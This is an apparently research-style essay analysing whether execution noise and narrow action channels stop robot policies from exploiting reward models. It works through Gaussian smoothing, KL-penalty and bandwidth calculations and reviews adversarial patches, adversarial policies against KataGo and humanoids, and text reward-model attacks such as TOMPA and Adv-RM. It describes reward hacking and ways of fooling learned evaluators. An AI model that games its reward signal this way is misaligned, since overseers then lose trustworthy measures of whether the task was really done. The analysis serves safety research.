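Hardly any authors explicitly state the selection claim for reward models. Eykholt and colleagues wrote about defences for road-sign classifiers, and Athalye and colleagues about image classifiers and random changes to their input. FAR.AI comes closer in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It guesses that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task, but it doesn't argue that noise steers a policy towards robust exploits, which is an inference from the mathematics.

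Let θ be the policy's weights, and let n be one draw of all the random errors in the motors, joints and camera, from a distribution N. Let v(θ, n) be the video that results, and r the reward model's score. Training then looks for the θ that maximizes

E_{n∼N} [ r(v(θ, n)) ].

This has the same form as the EOT objective. The policy's weights replace the colouring, the robot's random errors replace the camera angles, and the reward model's score replaces the log-probability of "rifle". Each training episode includes a fresh draw of the noise, so training favours exploits that work nearly every time, even if nobody set out to look for robust behaviour.

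A policy that trains on a real robot samples the actual noise, whereas Athalye and colleagues had to guess the distribution of lighting and colour errors. If the noise stays the same in deployment, an exploit that was reliable in training will stay reliable. EOT penalizes any change to how the object looks, while the reward formula has no such penalty. Engineers often penalize movement away from the initial policy, which limits the search in a similar way, but that penalty applies to improvements as well as exploits.

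The pressure towards robustness is weaker in policy training, however, because ordinary reward training averages the reward itself, while EOT averages a logarithm. Take one exploit that scores 0.98 on half its attempts and 0.02 on the rest, and another that always scores 0.5. Both average 0.5, so ordinary reward training gives them equal value. Their average logarithms are about −1.97 and −0.69, so EOT ranks the steady one much higher. Policy training may therefore settle on an exploit that often fails, if it scores highly enough when it works.

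A more serious gap is that a reward-model exploit has to compete with the intended behaviour, whereas EOT's adversarial examples do not. Because a turtle is not a rifle, the attacker can succeed only through a classifier error. A robot, however, can earn a high score by opening the right drawer. Averaging over noise favours whatever scores best on average, so if the intended behaviour scores best, averaging filters out the exploits. EOT's success shows that image classifiers have errors that survive noise, but not that a reward model's errors outscore a finished task or are easier for a policy to learn.

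EOT also had the network's gradients, which a policy learning by trial and error does not.

### Noisy channels that were not narrow

The attacks described above all crossed channels that were noisy but not low-bandwidth. Liu and colleagues used a patch of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, which gave them 7,500 numbers to set freely. Before testing, they adjusted these numbers 8,000 times, each time using a sample from each of ten tasks. Printing and photography blur some of that detail, but much of it remains.

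A robot arm has far fewer variables to work with. Robometer's eight frames show eight poses of a seven-joint arm, which gives 56 numbers, plus a few more for the gripper, the drawers and anything the robot has moved. These numbers aren't independent, because the arm has to travel from one pose to the next. The robot can push objects around, cover them or turn them to face the camera, but it can't repaint them, so it can't produce most of the patterns that EOT finds.

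A comparison of patch sizes by Lu, Yu and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of bandwidth in this literature. In one of their harder transfer tests, the victim succeeded on 97% of tasks without a patch, and larger patches reduced that rate more.

| Share of the image covered | Task success |
|---|---|
| 3% | 79.75% |
| 5% | 61.5% |
| 7% | 39% |
| 10% | 20.75% |

Attackers who controlled fewer pixels did less damage, as expected if bandwidth matters. But a larger patch also covers more of the robot's view, so the extra damage could come from bandwidth, coverage or both. Even the smallest patch, at 3% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, contains about 4,500 colour values, far more than the arm's 56 numbers.

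A robot might get around this limit by using a pattern already in the room. When Liu and colleagues moved one of their finished patches from under the target object to other parts of the table, FastWAM's success rate rose from about 35% to between 76% and 85%. A pattern's location can therefore matter a lot, and placing a flat square takes only three numbers, two for position and one for angle. If a poster, logo or screen happened to confuse the reward model, a robot could exploit it with very little bandwidth by moving it into view or moving something out of the way. How often ordinary objects confuse reward models is unknown, and a pattern that nobody designed is much less likely to do so than an optimized patch.

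The results on physical attacks therefore show that noise alone is not enough to block exploits, but they leave open what a narrow channel does. They also suggest that the two limits could reinforce each other. Athalye and colleagues needed larger changes to the object as they widened the range of views, and they could adjust thousands of colour values to make them. A robot that faces more noise would also need to change the scene more conspicuously, but it has far fewer ways to do so. Noise and low bandwidth together might therefore eliminate exploits that would survive either limit alone. This applies mainly to exploits that depend on finely tuned patterns, rather than to those that need only a simple action, such as opening the wrong drawer.

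## What noise and bandwidth do to an exploit, calculated

A simple model shows how much noise lowers the average score of an exploit that depends on precision, and whether the intended behaviour or a broader exploit then scores highest. The inputs are invented, so the results illustrate how the quantities interact and are not measurements of any robot.

### The average score of an exploit under noise

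Suppose a robot makes a single movement that d numbers describe, for example three for the position of its hand and three for the hand's orientation. One exact movement, a₀, earns the exploit's full score h. Around it the score falls away in a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve:

r(a) = h · exp(−‖a − a₀‖² / 2w²).

Here ‖a − a₀‖ is the distance between the actual movement and the ideal one, and the width w measures how much error the exploit tolerates. At a distance of w, the score is 61% of h. Execution noise adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers.

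The policy does best by aiming at a₀ itself, and its average score is then the bump averaged over the errors. With one dimension and an error e, this is

∫ h · exp(−e²/2w²) · exp(−e²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) de.

The integral takes three steps:

1. The two exponentials multiply to a single one, exp(−e²/2s²), where 1/s² = 1/w² + 1/σ². This gives s = wσ/√(w² + σ²).
2. The area under exp(−e²/2s²) is s√(2π).
3. Multiplying that area by h/(σ√(2π)) leaves h · s/σ, which equals h · w/√(w² + σ²).

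Because the errors are independent, the same factor applies once for each dimension, so

average peak = h · (w² / (w² + σ²))^(d/2).

*Closed Form for Some Gaussian Convolutions* (Mobahi, 2016) proves a more general version, which covers sums of many bumps and aims that miss the centre. It shows that noise also widens the bump, from w to √(w² + σ²). Noise lowers the exploit's height more when there are more dimensions. When the noise is as large as the exploit's width, the exploit keeps 71% of its height in one dimension but only 12.5% in six.

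### When noise selects and when it filters

The following table uses six dimensions and σ = 0.1. If one unit stands for 10 cm, the hand typically misses by about 1 cm along each axis, the narrow exploit tolerates about 2 mm of error, and the broad behaviours tolerate about 5 cm.

| Behaviour | Height h | Width w | Average peak with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exploit | 10 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
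| Broad exploit | 2 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| Weaker broad exploit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Intended behaviour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Intended behaviour, precise task | 1 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

Without noise, the narrow exploit scores highest. With noise, its average reward falls almost to zero, and the result depends on how highly the reward model scores the best broad exploit. If that exploit has a height of 2, it averages 1.78 against 0.89 for the intended behaviour, so noise selects it. If its height is only 0.8, it averages 0.71 and the intended behaviour wins, so the same noise filters exploits out.

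Noise does harm when the task itself is delicate, such as pushing a plug into a socket. An intended behaviour with a width of 0.05 earns 1 without noise, more than the 0.8 that the weaker broad exploit earns. With noise, the intended behaviour earns only 0.008, about one ninetieth of what that exploit earns. Even a broad exploit of height 0.01 would then earn more.

At any given noise level, two behaviours of equal width lose the same proportion of their height, so noise can't reverse their order. This probably describes the drawer task fairly well, because pulling the upper drawer takes about as much precision as pulling the middle one.

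A small amount of noise is enough to remove the narrow exploit's lead. Setting two averages equal and solving for σ shows that the broad exploit of height 2 overtakes it at a σ of about 0.017, and the intended behaviour does so at about 0.022, which is close to the narrow exploit's width. Less noise is needed if scores have a ceiling. If the narrow exploit gets the maximum score of 1 and the intended behaviour gets 0.64, the average score Robometer gives the initial policy's successes in the drawer task, the intended behaviour moves ahead at a σ of about 0.008.

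However, if we use the Franka arm's rated repeatability of 0.1 mm as σ, the noise is only 0.001 on this scale and the narrow exploit still averages 9.9. Noise that small would do much damage only to exploits that need an accuracy of around a tenth of a millimetre.

The formula also assumes that an exploit needs the same precision in every dimension. Suppose the exploit of height 10 has a width of 0.02 in one dimension, such as the angle at which the gripper catches the light, and 0.5 in the other five. It then averages 1.78, exactly the same as the broad exploit of height 2. An exploit that needs precision can therefore survive if it needs it in only a few dimensions.

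Longer behaviours could have a much larger d. The drawer policy makes 75 decisions in an episode, and if each had to hit six numbers, d would be 450. A behaviour of width 0.5 would then keep only 0.015% of its height, and the robot could hardly do anything. Real robots manage because they see new images between decisions and can correct their errors, and because many different movements lead to the same result. The effective d is therefore the number of uncorrected errors that change the score. It is probably small for opening a drawer, but it could be large for an exploit that depends on exact timing throughout an episode, in which case noise would be a strong defence.

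### Noise that the policy can reduce

*Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) uses the same averaging for a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its own choices. Exploration noise therefore flattens a narrow exploit during training just as motor noise does, but training can reduce exploration noise and not motor noise.

Nachum and colleagues prove that as the variance of the policy's noise increases, the average score changes at a rate equal to half its second derivative with respect to the action. That derivative is negative at the top of a peak, so a policy there scores higher by becoming less random. The proportional gain is greatest on narrow peaks. If exploration noise shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the narrow exploit's average score rises from 0.0006 to 5.1, well above the broad exploit's 2.0. An engineer who relied on exploration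 noise for protection could therefore lose that protection late in training, because the policy had become more consistent. The variances of independent noise sources add, so execution noise still sets a minimum on the total after exploration noise has gone.

Other methods smooth the scores without disturbing the robot. In *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*, Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026) train a policy that turns random numbers into an action. They guide it with the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed estimate of each action's value. The smoothing is heavy near the random starting point and vanishes near the finished action, so a narrow peak hidden at first can reappear.

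Smoothing can also make training easier. Nachum and colleagues point out that, in a one-dimensional example, it removes local minima from the average score and never adds any. A policy that improves in small steps then has fewer places to get stuck on its way to a broad peak, whether that peak comes from doing the task or from an exploit.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a related proof about policies in general to argue that if the average score stays high when the policy's weights change a little, it also stays high when the actions change a little. The paper presents this kind of flatness as a defence against exploits. In the bump model, a preference for flat peaks has the same limitation as noise, because it helps when exploits are narrower than the intended behaviour but favours them when they are wider.

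### How many bits an exploit needs

Bandwidth calls for a different calculation. Suppose the initial policy produces some outcome with probability p, and training is to make that outcome certain. The smallest change that does so discards all other executions and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/p. Measured in bits, the new policy's distance from the old one is then

log₂(1/p).

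The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an execution's new and old probabilities. The wrong-object failure occurs in 14.1% of the initial drawer policy's executions, so making it certain takes 2.8 bits per episode. Making a one-in-a-billion outcome certain takes about 30 bits.

The initial policy succeeds 17.2% of the time, so making it always succeed takes 2.5 bits. A bandwidth limit that stopped the policy from always opening the wrong drawer would therefore almost stop it from always opening the right one. Low bandwidth works better against exploits that the initial policy almost never produces, provided the intended behaviour is much more common.

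An action channel can supply far more than 30 bits. In information theory, a channel with Gaussian noise carries at most

½ · log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

bits per dimension and step. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the commands divided by the variance of the errors. At a ratio of 1, where the errors are as large as the commands themselves, each dimension carries half a bit. Six dimensions carry 3 bits per step, and 300 steps carry 900 bits. Ten steps are enough for 30 bits.

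Even if the errors were ten times as large as the commands, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, an episode would still carry about 13 bits, enough to pick one outcome in 7,000. A robot that noisy would be useless, so noise that engineers would tolerate is unlikely to reduce the capacity below what the exploit requires.

Noise reduces bandwidth by limiting how precisely an action can be set. Suppose each of six coordinates can take values over a range of 1. The narrow exploit requires setting all six to within 0.02, which takes 6 · log₂(50), or about 34 bits. Noise of 0.1 limits a single attempt to roughly 6 · log₂(10), or 20 bits. That is 14 bits too few, so the attempt has about a one in 16,000 chance of hitting the target. The smoothing formula gives nearly the same answer, with the narrow exploit reduced to about 1/17,600 of its height.

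### Why capacity overstates control

The figure of 900 bits is an upper bound, and a robot's usable control over its score is probably far below it.

Engineers approach capacity by encoding a message across many noisy steps and building a receiver that decodes it. A cabinet and a reward model don't decode anything, so they can't use the information in the commands to correct the result if 300 small errors push the drawer off course. The arm also can't jump freely from one position to the next, so successive commands are less independent than the formula assumes. Many of the distinctions that survive the noise are still lost, because the camera's frames look the same or the reward model gives them the same score.

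Even with enough bits, the arm may be physically unable to produce the right outcome. It can't repaint the cabinet, for example, however much capacity the channel has. The policy must also learn which commands to use, and a capacity calculation leaves out how hard that is.

In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues found that training against Robometer had changed the policy by an average KL divergence of 2.46 nats per decision. At about 1.44 bits per nat, that comes to roughly 266 bits over 75 decisions. The change in how often the robot succeeded, opened the wrong drawer or failed in some other way corresponds to only about 0.13 bits. Nearly all of the change in the policy was in details that didn't affect the type of outcome.

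The selector with 24 stored options needs far fewer bits. The selectors that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer moved an average of about 3 bits from a uniform choice, out of a possible 4.6. That is slightly more than the 2.8 bits calculated for the wrong drawer, but the comparison is rough because the selectors started from their own mix of outcomes.

These calculations rest on several assumptions:

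- The bump model gives every behaviour a single, isolated peak with the same width in all dimensions. Real scores may have ridges, plateaus and many neighbouring peaks.
- The errors are Gaussian, independent and centred on zero, and their size doesn't depend on what the robot does. A robot might reduce its errors by moving slowly or bracing its hand against the cabinet.
- The robot acts once and can't correct itself.
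- Training finds the behaviour with the highest average score, however rare that behaviour is at the start.
- The capacity figure assumes a fixed limit on the variance of the commands, fresh noise at every step and an ideal code.

### The best policy under a penalty

Training usually keeps the policy near its starting point, so an exploit can become more common without earning the highest score.

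The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, β determines how much extra reward justifies moving a given distance. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, derives step by step why the best policy reweights the initial one by exp(r/β). For executions τ with scores r(τ), the objective is

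Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)],

where the probabilities π(τ) must add up to 1.

1. Add λ · (Σ π(τ) − 1) to the objective to enforce that condition, and set the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to zero. This gives r(τ) − β(log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] + 1) + λ = 0.
2. Solve for the new probability: π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) · exp((λ − β)/β).
3. The last factor is the same for every execution. Choose it so that the probabilities add up to 1.

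The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the result as generalized Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. With β = 0.3, if one execution scores 0.3 more than another, the update multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, or about 2.7.

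The shares of executions with the same outcome can be added together. Each outcome's share is then multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the executions with that outcome, and the shares are rescaled to sum to 1.

In the drawer task, the initial policy succeeds in 17.2% of executions, opens the wrong drawer in 14.1% and fails in some other way in 68.7%. Robometer's average scores are 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The overall average of 0.32 implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a simplification, give every execution the average score of its outcome, and set β to 0.3:

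| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | exp(score/0.3) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 8.44 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 7.64 | 1.08 | 28% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.25 | 33% |

The wrong-object failure becomes twice as common even though Robometer scores it slightly below success. Success also becomes more common, and both replace the other failures, which score much lower. The whole shift amounts to about 0.4 bits per episode, so even a channel that allowed the policy only half a bit of choice would not rule it out.

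The value of β is a choice made for illustration, because Luo and colleagues limited the size of each training update instead of applying this exact penalty. Other values give a different mix:

| β | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 0% |

As the penalty weakens, the wrong-object failure first becomes more common, peaking at a share of about 37%. It becomes less common once hardly any other failures remain, because it scores slightly lower than success. Its share doesn't return to its starting level until β is below 0.02. The intended behaviour outscores every exploit throughout this table, so the filtering condition is met, but this guarantees a good result only if training runs long enough with a weak enough penalty.

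### What averages leave out

Giving every execution the average score of its outcome ignores the spread within each outcome, which matters because an average of exponentials depends heavily on the highest scores. Suppose that 80% of the other failures scored 0.05 and 20% scored 0.70. Their mean would still be 0.18, but their average factor at β = 0.3 would be 3.0 instead of 1.8. After training, these other failures would make up 45% of executions, and the wrong-object failure would make up 23%.

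Because scores vary within each kind of outcome, training can also raise the average score by favouring better-looking executions, without changing the outcome. Training against Robometer raised the average score by 0.124. With average scores alone, the formula would explain that rise by increases of about 16 points in success and 11 in wrong-object failures. When Luo and colleagues used all the individual scores, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 and 7.2 points. The actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2, so the full formula was accurate for success but too low for wrong-object failures.

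The rows with a small β in the table are the least reliable for the same reason. When the penalty is weak, the few executions with the highest scores determine the result. If those are wrong-object failures, the policy will open the wrong drawer even though successes score higher on average.

### What an outcome competes with

Under a strong penalty the spread hardly matters. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome's share changes by a factor of roughly

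1 + (mean score of the outcome − mean score of all executions)/β.

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average, which is 0.32 here. The wrong-object failure scores 0.61, which is 0.29 above average. Success is 0.32 above average, and the other failures are 0.14 below it. The exploit only has to score above the robot's average, which is low because an unskilled robot mostly produces low-scoring failures.

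The right average to compare with depends on which outcomes the policy can trade for one another. Luo and colleagues show this with a second task, in which a robot must stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar-looking decoy lies nearby. The initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position, so if it picks up the decoy less often, it picks up the target more often. A decoy stack should therefore be compared with a target stack rather than with every failure.

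In one arrangement, Robometer gives decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so training should favor decoy stacks. After the cubes swap places, decoy stacks average 0.52 and target stacks 0.73. Decoy stacks still score well above the overall average of 0.34, but they score below target stacks, so they should become rarer. Both predictions held in training.

### Noise and the penalty together

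A policy can choose what to attempt but not which execution errors occur. Noise can therefore be included by putting the average score of each attempt into the exponent, as Luo and colleagues do with each stored option for their selector. Suppose noise turns half of all attempts at either drawer into other failures that score 0.18. An attempt at the middle drawer then averages 0.41, and an attempt at the upper drawer averages 0.395.

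With the same starting shares and β = 0.3, attempts at the middle drawer rise from 17% to about 28%, and attempts at the upper drawer rise from 14% to about 21%. Without noise, they would reach 38% and 28%. Noise slows the growth of both the exploit and the intended behaviour. It also narrows the gap between their scores from 0.03 to 0.015, so training favours the correct drawer even less.

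## Whether blind search can find robust exploits without gradients

Researchers used gradients to design physical adversarial examples, while a policy in training gets only a score for each behavior it tries. EOT's success may therefore show only that robust exploits exist, not that a robot would ever find one.

The lack of a gradient matters more when the searcher controls more numbers. The searcher can estimate the gradient by moving each number slightly up and slightly down and comparing the two scores. One estimate takes 15,000 scores for a patch with 7,500 colour values, but only 12 for an object whose position and rotation are set by six numbers. A narrow channel leaves a robot with fewer exploits but makes the remaining ones easier to find by trial and error.

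### Search over six numbers

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of search on 3D models of 30 familiar objects, such as a school bus and a park bench. The search changed only the object's pose, using three numbers for position and three for rotation. Like a robot that picks up an object and turns it in front of a camera, it couldn't paint a pattern on the object.

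The simplest method drew a new random pose each time. Inception v3, the target classifier, recognized 83% of ordinary views of these objects but only 3.09% of the random poses for the median object. Across all 30 objects, it assigned 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Some of the poses were hard, with the object upside down or far away. The classifier's correct answers were mostly for poses with the object near the camera, so distance probably explains part of the failure rate.

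The 3.09% figure makes blind search look more dangerous to a reward model than it is, because a classifier fails if it gives any of 999 wrong labels, while an exploit has to produce a high score. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, each would cover only about 0.1% of the poses.

A second experiment is closer to the robot's problem, because Alcorn and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance. They compared three methods, and started each from a promising pose that random sampling had found:

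- Random search kept drawing new poses, at the distances that had looked best so far. In the median case, it reached the chosen label in 78% of runs.
- Finite differences estimated a gradient by comparing the scores of neighbouring poses. This method reached the label in 92% of runs.
- The third method calculated a gradient through both the classifier and a special program that draws the object. It reached the label in only 32% of runs.

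This doesn't show that gradients are useless. The drawing program's gradients were approximate and turned out to be noisy, and its pictures differed slightly from those in the other two tests. Alcorn and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable. They also chose target labels from the 50 wrong answers that random search had produced most often for each object, which left out labels that are hard to reach by chance. Finite differences had an advantage too, since it used 18 scores per step to estimate the gradient, while random search used one per step.

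The most successful method needed only scores, which a policy also gets. A robot would struggle to copy it exactly, because the method compared neighbouring poses that differed by only 0.001 in each parameter, and execution noise would be much larger than that. Random search compares poses that are far apart, so noise should affect it less.

Reaching the label also didn't require a high probability. The median probability of the chosen label was 0.29 with random search and 0.41 with finite differences. A label can win with 0.29 when hundreds of others share the rest. But if a robot reward model gave an exploit a success probability of 0.29, that would be less than half the 0.64 that Robometer gives the average success in the drawer task.

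### Where gradients do worse than guessing

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, made a cleaner comparison using attacks that controlled only three numbers. The attacks could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of its width and height. The gradient method took 200 steps from a random start. Another attack tried ten random combinations and kept the one the classifier handled worst, and a grid search tried 775 combinations. The table shows how often standard classifiers still gave the right answer.

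| Pictures | No attack | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst of 10 random tries | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift fooled the classifier more often than 200 gradient steps did on all three sets of pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's error against the angle and shift, they found many small peaks where a method that only climbs gets stuck. For the digits they also found large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. Gradient methods do consistently find strong attacks that change individual pixels. So the advantage gradients gave patch designers doesn't necessarily carry over to attacks that work by shifting and rotating.

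These attacks could succeed with any wrong label, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly blind search would find one high score. They do show how the chance of a successful guess depends on the share of combinations that work. Engstrom and colleagues report that only a few combinations fooled the classifier on most pictures, but at least 20% did on a significant fraction of pictures. If 20% of combinations work, ten guesses have an 89% chance of finding one. If only one combination in 775 works, the chance is about 1.3%.

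### Whether the same pose fools another network

An exploit that fools several networks would be harder to fix by replacing the reward model. Alcorn and colleagues tested three other networks on poses that Inception v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%, while the object detector YOLOv3 failed on 75.5%.

The AlexNet figure is weak evidence because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The detector, YOLOv3, gives better evidence. It failed on about 19% of the poses that Inception v3 had recognized confidently, and it was about four times as likely to fail on poses that had fooled Inception v3.

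An exploit would transfer between reward models, however, only if the second model made the same mistake as the first. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its own. These rates are far above chance, but they suggest that a pose that earns a high score from one reward model would often fail to earn one from another.

### Policies that exploit their opponents

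Random search forgets each pose before trying the next. Policy training is less blind than that. If πθ(τ) is the probability that a policy with weights θ produces the execution τ, and r(τ) is its score, the average score is Σ πθ(τ) r(τ). Its gradient with respect to the weights is

Σ πθ(τ) · r(τ) · ∇θ log πθ(τ).

The formula contains the score but not its gradient. Training can therefore estimate which weight changes would raise the score without access to the reward model's internals, but only from executions that occur.

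Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used training of this kind against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. They kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker, which received a positive reward for winning, a negative reward for losing or drawing, and no other reward. The blocker could influence the runner only by moving its own body. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of games, so training started with very few wins to learn from.

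After 20 million time steps of training, less than 3% as many as the runner had, the new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the exploit worked through what the runner observed.

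In a sumo game, a player who falls loses at once, so the trained opponent could not win by lying down. It knelt in a stable position in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than a normal opponent did. Ruling out one kind of exploit sometimes left another that worked, but not against every victim.

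The number of joints also seemed to matter. The attack did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where the attacker's joint positions take 15 numbers instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. This fits the idea that low bandwidth protects the victim, although four-legged robots are also harder to topple than two-legged ones. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that such attacks still work when the victim observes only a few numbers that fully describe the situation, so a small observation is not a reliable defence.

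### Legal moves against KataGo

A Go player's action channel has no noise and is fairly narrow. On a full-sized board, a player has at most 362 options per turn, counting a pass, which is about 8.5 bits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that made only legal moves against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

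Their first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version.

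They repeated the attack on the defended program and got a different exploit. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it, usually while KataGo still rates its own win as almost certain. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the defended KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Without the extra rule, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when searching 10 million positions per move. Both trained opponents lose to human amateurs, so they did not win by being better at Go overall.

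This second exploit is broad enough for a person to use. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server without computer help. This wouldn't have worked if the exploit depended on one exact sequence of moves.

KataGo's developers then changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which the exploit was under way. By May 2023, the opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, using about half as much computation as its original training. After that, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now examined 4,096 positions per move. It still used a ring of stones, in a slightly different way.

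The search was not entirely blind, because the attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network, see what move it would make, and use this to plan ahead. An untrained player loses to KataGo nearly every time, so Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

Neither study attacked a reward model. The attackers could lead KataGo and the humanoids into a bad position move by move, while a reward model only scores behavior. They also had little chance of winning by playing well, since that would have meant outplaying a superhuman program with a fraction of its training. A robot that can already open drawers can earn its reward by doing the task. One that can't is closer to the attackers' situation, because the exploit may be its only way to get a high score.

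### Reward models for text

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) directly tests blind search on reward models with TOMPA, an attack that uses only the reward model's scores. A language model writes a response, and a fixed table replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with another, turning the text into gibberish. The reward model scores the gibberish, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

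For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses, and the training algorithm compares their scores R₁ to R₈. Response i gets the value

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores.

A positive value makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Even if all eight responses score badly, training reinforces the least bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a reward model that had ranked first on a leading benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

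| Text | Mean score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled responses before training | −18.15 | 1.125% |
| Scrambled responses after training | 43.78 | 100% |

Random gibberish never succeeded, so the reward model didn't just give high scores to strange inputs in general. Training started with very low scores and ended with text that beat GPT-5's answer in all 800 cases. A second way of scrambling the text succeeded in 97.6% of cases.

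At least some of these exploits look narrow. With the second kind of scrambling, full responses scored above 30, but cutting them from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the score to about 7, well below GPT-5's average. Zhang and colleagues didn't test random token replacement, the closest equivalent of execution noise, but an exploit that fails without its last eighth might not withstand much noise.

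A robot has much less freedom than this. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a language model can send up to 17 bits per token and about 35,000 bits per full response, without any noise. The generous upper limit for a very noisy robot arm was 900 bits. TOMPA therefore shows what trial and error can find in a high-bandwidth, noiseless channel. It also makes honest success very hard, because the language model starts far from being able to undo the scrambling and write a proper answer, though it could in principle learn to.

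Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a related attack called Adv-RM, which leaves the text unscrambled. It looks for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores badly. Let R₁ be the score from the target model, R₂ the score from the second model, and T the average score that the initial policy's responses get from the target. The attacking policy earns

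R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

Here λ, usually above 1, sets how strongly the attack avoids responses that the second model scores highly. The constant C is large enough that a response that misses the threshold always earns less than one that passes it.

The comparison with ordinary training matters more for robots than the attack itself. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy on the target reward model's scores alone, for three times the length that gave the best results. Human judges then checked how often each method produced a response that the target scored above a better alternative.

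| Reward model | Ordinary training, continued too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

Ordinary training found far fewer exploits, although each figure has a standard error of up to about six points. In a separate test with simulated preferences, the overtrained policy often still wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. A robot's training resembles the middle column, because nobody tells the policy which high-scoring behaviour is bad. The Adv-RM and TOMPA results are therefore better evidence of which exploits exist than of how often normal training would find them.

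Several exploits that Adv-RM found were simple. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation. Exploits found on one reward model rarely worked on another. When Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad responses to a reward model's training data in each round, the attack stopped working after two rounds, but KataGo's weakness was harder to remove.

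### Why blind search favours broad exploits

Guessing finds large targets sooner than small ones. If a fraction p of the policy's attempts would produce an exploit, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a movement has six coordinates, each ranging from 0 to 1, and a policy tries values evenly across each range. A broad exploit that works across half of each range has p = 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. A narrow exploit that works across only a fiftieth of each range has p = 0.02⁶, or about one in 16 billion. In 5,040 attempts, the number in one run of the drawer experiment, the policy would hit the broad exploit about 79 times and have about a one in three million chance of ever hitting the narrow one.

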